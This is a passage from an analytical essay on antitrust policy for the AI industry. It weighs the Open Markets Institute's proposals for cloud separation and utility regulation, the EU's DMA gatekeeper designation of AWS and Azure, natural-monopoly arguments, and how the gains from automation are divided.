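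A year earlier, *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) similarly predicted that the first successful agents would probably belong to platform companies, partly because people like the convenience of a company they already use. But it also calls agents a major opportunity to challenge the incumbents. A new company might replace today's gatekeepers and then behave like them.

*Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, a report on the European Union's Digital Markets Act, separates two risks that the institute's argument tends to treat as one. The more immediate risk is that existing platforms will block independent agents, and the more distant one is that agents will become gatekeepers themselves and steer what people buy. Amazon's lawsuit to keep the startup Perplexity's agents off its shopping site, which FitzGerald (2026) covers for the institute in *The Corner Newsletter*, concerns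 the immediate risk. Amazon has its own agents, so it could gain by excluding others. An online store can also have legitimate reasons to control automated visitors, such as security, and the lawsuit alone does not show which motive matters more.

There is still little evidence of the more distant risk that users could become locked in to particular agents. France's competition authority warned of this in a 2026 opinion, but the opinion is advisory and does not accuse any company of breaking the law, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*.

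### Barnett's case for the partnerships

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks regulators have misread these deals. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett 2026), he argues that the deals reflect an efficient division of labor. Cloud companies are good at raising capital and running data centers, while developers are good at building models. A partnership lets a developer enter the market without first building its own data centers, and it lowers the cost of raising money. Most developers also work with several large companies, which makes it harder for any one company to cut a developer off.

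Barnett is skeptical of the broader theory that a company can extend its dominance from one market into the next. He says that antitrust scholars generally accept it only in particular circumstances, and otherwise regard bundling as harmless or useful. One reason for doubt is that if the rival's model is better than its own, the invented cloud company may earn more by charging the rival a higher price for computing than by driving it out. The higher price would still hurt model developers.

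He also argues that leaders in digital markets often fall suddenly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did in mobile phones. This is less reassuring than he suggests, because a market can change leaders quickly and then stay concentrated for many years. Apple and Google displaced Nokia and BlackBerry and have dominated smartphone software ever since.

Barnett's account runs to the end of 2025, and later changes to OpenAI's contract fit it well. OpenAI was supposedly under Microsoft's control, yet it found other suppliers and negotiated better terms. But OpenAI is an unusual customer. A startup that spends $10 million a year on computing cannot bargain like one that brings in $10 billion a quarter, so the most publicized deals show little about how suppliers treat small developers.

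Better evidence would come from the cloud companies' records. The institute's account would be stronger if in-house teams and partners regularly got scarce chips sooner than independent developers who offered the same price for similar orders at the same time. If the differences disappeared after accounting for the size, timing and length of the orders, that would favor Barnett's account. The full contracts would also help, especially the terms on how much of its computing a developer must buy from its investor and what it pays to leave. So would records of how long it took developers to switch providers, when they tried, and whether they lost customers as a result.

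## Which remedies the institute proposes and whether they fit the problem

The Open Markets Institute proposes rules that would remove either cloud companies' ability to discriminate against rival developers or their incentive to do so. It does not want to wait for better evidence of how the companies treat those developers. The proposals fit cloud computing fairly well, and the European Union has begun to act on one of them. They fit foundation models less well, and the institute's 2025 plan for the White House contains nothing specific to chips, the most concentrated layer it discusses.

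### The plan for the White House

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, the Open Markets Institute objected that the administration was equating innovation with protecting Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. The institute made six main proposals.

| Proposal | How it would work | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Block harmful mergers and partnerships | Agencies would challenge deals under existing antitrust law | Giants spreading across layers, and entrenchment |
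| Divest businesses with conflicts of interest | A company that abused a monopoly might have to sell its cloud business | Giants operating in several layers, and self-preferencing |
| Regulate cloud computing as a utility | Providers would have to serve everyone on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms | Foreclosure and self-preferencing |
| Build public computing capacity | Government would fund supercomputers or networks of smaller facilities | Concentration in cloud computing |
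| Support open-source AI | Government would invest in open models and encourage their use | Concentration in models, and entrenchment |
| Require consent for training data | Developers would need permission before using creative work | Unpaid use of creators' work |

The last proposal is the odd one out, because it protects the people who supply data and does not directly make AI companies compete.

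On mergers, the institute relies on Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bars purchases of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition. The law covers partial stakes, so agencies could use it against a cloud company's investment in a model developer. It is harder to apply to a simple contract to rent computing power.

The plan would force a sale only after enforcers had found monopolistic behavior. That could take years, because there is little public evidence of such behavior in AI. The institute also suggests milder remedies, such as letting customers move their data between foundation models and limiting how a company uses data from one business in another. If a company secretly loosened its privacy terms to train on users' data, regulators could make it delete the data and the resulting algorithms.

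The institute wants utility rules for the cloud partly to protect free speech. It points out that Amazon suspended the social network Parler after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol and had earlier dropped WikiLeaks under pressure from Senator Joseph Lieberman. A duty to serve all customers would have made both decisions harder. But the WikiLeaks case also shows a risk in the proposal, since a government that regulates cloud companies has more ways to pressure them.

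Public computing would help researchers and startups that cannot afford commercial prices, but it could hardly match the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest tech companies invest each year. A public data center would also probably run on chips from Nvidia or another TSMC customer, which would add to demand at the most concentrated layers of the AI stack.

The institute's standard for open-source AI calls for transparency about training data as well as open weights. But openness does not guarantee independence from the tech giants, since the best American open-weight model in December 2026 came from Amazon.

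### Separating the cloud from its owners

The institute went further two months later with *Engineering the Cloud Commons* (2025). In it, Max von Thun and Claire Lavin propose requiring dominant technology companies to sell their cloud businesses, which would then operate independently. The requirement would apply generally, not as a penalty for proven misconduct. They also propose a dedicated regulator to audit and stress-test providers, make their services work together, and ensure that customers can take their data elsewhere.

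Separation and utility regulation solve different problems. The hypothetical cloud company in the previous section could gain from cutting off a rival only because its own model might win the rival's customers. After separation, it would have no model to sell, so it would lose that reason to cut off the rival.

An independent cloud company could still charge too much, though. If Amazon sold its cloud business to new shareholders, the market would be as concentrated as before. Separation would make it easier for customers to leave only where the parent company's other products had locked them in. Microsoft, for example, could no longer use its control of Windows to favor Azure.

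Utility rules leave the motive for discrimination in place and rely on a regulator to stop it. That is fairly easy if a cloud company charges a rival a higher listed price, but much harder if it gives the rival slower technical support or later delivery of scarce chips. The regulator would need internal records that outsiders currently lack.

The institute also argues that concentration makes essential services fragile, citing the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. The outage is a poor example for separation, because it started with a faulty update to security software on Windows computers and would have happened whoever owned the clouds. Stress tests and backup plans are a better remedy for that kind of failure.

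Researchers outside the institute have reached a similar diagnosis. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator identifies five market failures in the cloud: concentration, vertical integration, conglomerate effects, opaque pricing and high switching costs (Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Analysis Outlines Solutions to Fix Lack of Competition and Security*). Separation would deal with vertical integration and conglomerate effects, but opaque pricing and high switching costs need rules about how cloud companies sell their services.

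### What Europe has done

Von Thun and Colville adapted these ideas to Europe in the Open Markets Institute's *Taming the Hyperscalers* in February 2026. They want a central EU body to oversee dominant cloud providers and a formal duty to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access. They also want to move toward either full separation or "functional" separation, in which the cloud business keeps its owner but runs at arm's length from the rest of the company.

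Their most immediate request was for the European Commission to speed up its designation of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and to open an investigation into Google's cloud under the same law. The DMA is an EU law that places special duties on gatekeepers, which are large platforms that businesses need in order to reach customers.

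The Commission designated AWS and Azure as gatekeepers on December 8, 2026, according to *La UE pone bajo vigilancia la nube de Amazon y Microsoft* (2026), from the Spanish news site El Folio. They are the first cloud services designated under the law, and their owners have until June 2027 to comply. Amazon says it will appeal.

Neither service met the DMA's numerical thresholds, which include user numbers, so the Commission had to show with other evidence that they were important gateways with a lasting position. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), published that June, cited their size and investment, high switching costs and large ecosystems. It also said AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor" in how customers chose a cloud, and that AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of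 the new demand from AI within their own ecosystems. This supports the institute's view that strength in one layer helps in another, although customers may also stay because the combined service is better.

Microsoft and the institute have both complained about Google's exclusion. After the preliminary decision, Von Thun had warned in the institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* that regulating only the other two could give Google an unfair advantage. He has a point, since Google's cloud is smaller but gaining market share, and Google also makes its own chips and models.

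It is less clear what the designation will change. Before the decision, Antonio Manganelli argued in *Integrated Intermediation, Indirect Ecosystem Capture, and the Case for Cloud Neutrality* that the DMA suits two-sided platforms but fits the cloud badly. An app store deals with both developers and phone users, but a cloud company sells computing to, say, a bank, whose customers may never know which cloud it uses.

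The Commission evidently decided that a cloud service can still be a gateway, but the law's duties reflect its origins. Its main ban on self-preferencing covers how a gatekeeper ranks products, so it doesn't cover a cloud company that gives its own model team the first pick of new chips. Its rule on fair access terms applies to app stores, search engines and social networks. The duties on switching and moving data fit the cloud better.

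The Commission opened a separate investigation in November 2025 into whether the DMA's duties work for the cloud, which could lead to changes. In *Open Markets Submits Review of the Digital Markets Act*, the institute accepts that parts of the law "fit uneasily" with cloud and AI services and says both will probably need their own rules as well as antitrust cases.

The Commission has so far preferred to use its existing tools for AI. According to Slaughter and May's *Cloud and AI in focus for DMA*, it has not ruled out designating some AI services as virtual assistants or creating a new category for them. Rules for virtual assistants might suit the personal agents that Colville worries about, because those agents stand between users and sellers.

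Ownership separation is still a long way off in Europe. *What the EU Needs to Do to Challenge Big Tech Cloud Dominance*, published by Tech Policy Press, broadly supports the EU's direction but prioritizes achievable, short-term improvements because the problem is urgent.

### Natural monopoly and the case for a breakup

Whether to break up a dominant company or regulate it depends partly on what it costs to have several companies do the same job. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several can. In symbols, if C is the cost of producing a given quantity, then

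C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for any way of dividing the output between two firms. This often happens when a product has a high fixed cost, which a firm pays once, and a low marginal cost, which it pays for each extra customer.

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $10 a year, and there are 100 million customers. One firm would spend $1 billion on training and $1 billion on service in the first year, or $20 per customer. Two firms that split the customers evenly would each have to train a model, so together they would spend $3 billion, or $30 per customer. If competition pushed the price down to $10, neither would recover its training costs, and one would probably leave the market.

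In that situation, splitting the firm wastes $1 billion, and the textbook answer is to keep one firm and regulate its price. But if the monopoly were unregulated and charged $60, customers would be better off with two firms charging $30, despite the waste.

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, but they expected strong competition among less capable ones. They recommended keeping the market open to challengers, stopping a monopoly in models from spreading to the products built on them, and setting quality standards for the top models, including standards for safety and reliability.

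Goldstein and Salib argue that even general-purpose models as advanced as these are not a natural monopoly. They accept that training the best model is enormously expensive, but say that matching it six months later is cheap. Each gain in capability takes disproportionately more computing, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level. A company that follows closely can therefore avoid most of the leader's costs. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, which followed OpenAI's GPT-4o.

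Goldstein and Salib also argue that user data matters less than it did. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Good engineers can build such environments without a billion users. Goldstein and Salib note that the earlier papers on natural monopoly predate both this change and DeepSeek's release.

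This does not show that several developers are cheaper than one, because four companies that each train a similar model still spend more on training than one company would. Goldstein and Salib's stronger point is that a leader cannot keep its advantage for long, and faster progress may justify the extra spending. The three-month gap that Raschka found in December 2026 supports this point for most uses. If one developer pulled far enough ahead, Vipra and Korinek's concern would still apply to customers who will pay a great deal for the best model.

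The two papers lead to different policies. If the top model is a natural monopoly, governments should regulate its developer and keep it from taking over neighboring markets. Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing for now, even if developers have some market power, because the prospect of temporary profits encourages them to innovate. They consider controls on price and quality especially harmful. Governments could still block some mergers under their argument, because it depends on competitors close behind the leader, and a leader that could buy them all would face much less pressure.

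The institute proposes separating cloud computing from the companies' other businesses, which would leave each cloud business whole. Nobody would have to build the same data center twice, so natural monopoly is not an objection to the plan. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave cloud computing, chips and vertical integration out of their analysis, so their essay does not settle the dispute over that separation. The institute does not propose splitting a model developer into several smaller ones, and neither paper gives a reason to do so.

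Natural monopoly is also a weak argument for regulating the cloud as a utility. Data centers are expensive, but three companies run them on an enormous scale and Google has gained ground from third place, which suggests a cloud company can keep its costs low without serving the whole market. In *Cloud computing is too important to be left to the Big Three*, von Thun argues instead that people now depend on the cloud to pay taxes, check in for flights and see medical results. But people also depend on food, which many competing shops can sell without utility regulation. The better argument is that customers cannot easily leave a cloud provider once they have built their systems around it. If new rules made switching cheap, the case for controlling prices would weaken.

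### Who gets the savings when AI replaces workers

Market power in AI also affects how the gains from automation are divided. Suppose a business pays a worker $50 for a task that an AI system could do for $10 in running costs. A monopoly supplier could charge $48. The business would save $2 and the supplier would make $38, which is almost all of the gain. The worker would need another job, and would lose $20 if it paid only $30.

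With strong competition among AI suppliers, the price would fall toward $10. The business would then save about $40, and its own competitors would push it to pass much of that on to customers. The worker would still lose $20. Cheaper AI might displace more workers, because it would be worth buying for tasks that people do for $40 or $30.

The example assumes that AI does the task equally well and that the worker finds another job. If the worker could earn only $5 elsewhere, the business would still buy the AI, but the economy as a whole would be $5 worse off, since it would spend $10 on AI to free up labor worth $5.

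The institute's remedies could spread the benefits of AI more widely, but they would not protect the people it replaces. In its plan for the White House, the institute asks agencies to enforce existing labor standards but offers nothing specific for displaced workers. Callaci's work with Vaheesan on antitrust and labor is mostly about companies that hold down pay and conditions, which is a different problem from companies no longer needing workers.

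### Would paying for data protect the incumbents?

The Open Markets Institute defends its opt-in system for training data by arguing that AI depends on a continuing supply of good writing and art, and that creators need payment to keep producing it.

Licensing costs would burden small developers more than large ones. A $100 million licensing bill is 1% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but twice the annual revenue of a startup that brings in $50 million. The startup would also have fewer lawyers to negotiate with thousands of owners. A developer that gives away an open model may have little revenue to pay with, so the proposal could hurt the open-source projects that the institute wants governments to support.

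If the rule applied only to future training, it could make this worse, because established developers would keep whatever their models had already learned from unlicensed work, while newcomers would have to pay. The institute's idea of deleting improperly trained algorithms might close that gap, but the institute presents it mainly as a remedy for broken promises to users.

The plan does not address whether licensing would favor rich incumbents, which would depend largely on how the licenses were designed. Fees set as a share of revenue would cost a small developer less, and a ban on exclusive deals would stop Google from buying sole access to an archive. Collective licenses, which let a developer pay one organization for many owners' work, would reduce the cost of negotiating. But they would work best if nearly all creators joined, and an opt-in system has to let creators refuse.

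### Would separation reduce investment?

When the Commission announced its preliminary view in June 2026, Amazon objected that gatekeeper status risked deterring European investment and innovation, according to ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks deterring European investment and innovation*. Amazon has an obvious interest in saying so, and the DMA's duties are far milder than a forced sale.

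The concern is more serious for separation. A company that owns both a cloud and a model can plan its chips, data centers and software together, and knows its own model will use some of the computing capacity it builds. Google's TPUs are an example of what this can produce. An independent cloud company would need long contracts with developers to get the same assurance. Even the prospect of a forced sale could delay construction while investors waited to find out who would own what was built.

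The effect may be smaller, because Amazon's cloud business is growing fast and should be able to raise money on its own, and developers might buy more from a cloud company that did not compete with them. But any fall in construction would affect competition as well as growth, because cutting off a rival is most profitable when computing is scarce.

The institute's reply is only partial. It told the White House that concentration harms innovation "far more than regulation does" and that research finds dominant companies less innovative than startups. That argument is about new ideas more than funding for data centers. *Engineering the Cloud Commons* also proposes public investment, but von Thun and Lavin say the state should not try to replace private companies as the main provider. Functional separation would be a less disruptive first test than a sale, because regulators could see whether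 rival developers got better treatment before deciding whether to require one.

### If the boom ends

Scherer's report for the institute, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, opposes rescuing large technology companies if AI investment collapses. The economic case is strong because even the expectation of a bailout favors incumbents. Investors who expect the government to cover large losses will lend more cheaply to companies that seem too important to fail. Those companies can then build more than customers need and outspend smaller rivals.

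But the institute also describes the cloud as essential infrastructure. A government could not let the computers that hospitals and banks rely on shut down just because their owner had made a bad investment in AI. It could keep the services running while shareholders and lenders took the losses, much as a bankrupt airline can keep flying. This would be easier if the cloud were already a separate business with its own accounts.

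A crash without bailouts could still increase concentration, because the largest surviving companies would be the most likely buyers of cheap chips and data centers. US merger law can allow an otherwise illegal purchase if the target is failing and no buyer less harmful to competition is available. Enforcers would therefore need to look for other buyers early, and governments could buy some of the equipment themselves for the public computing programs that the institute wants.
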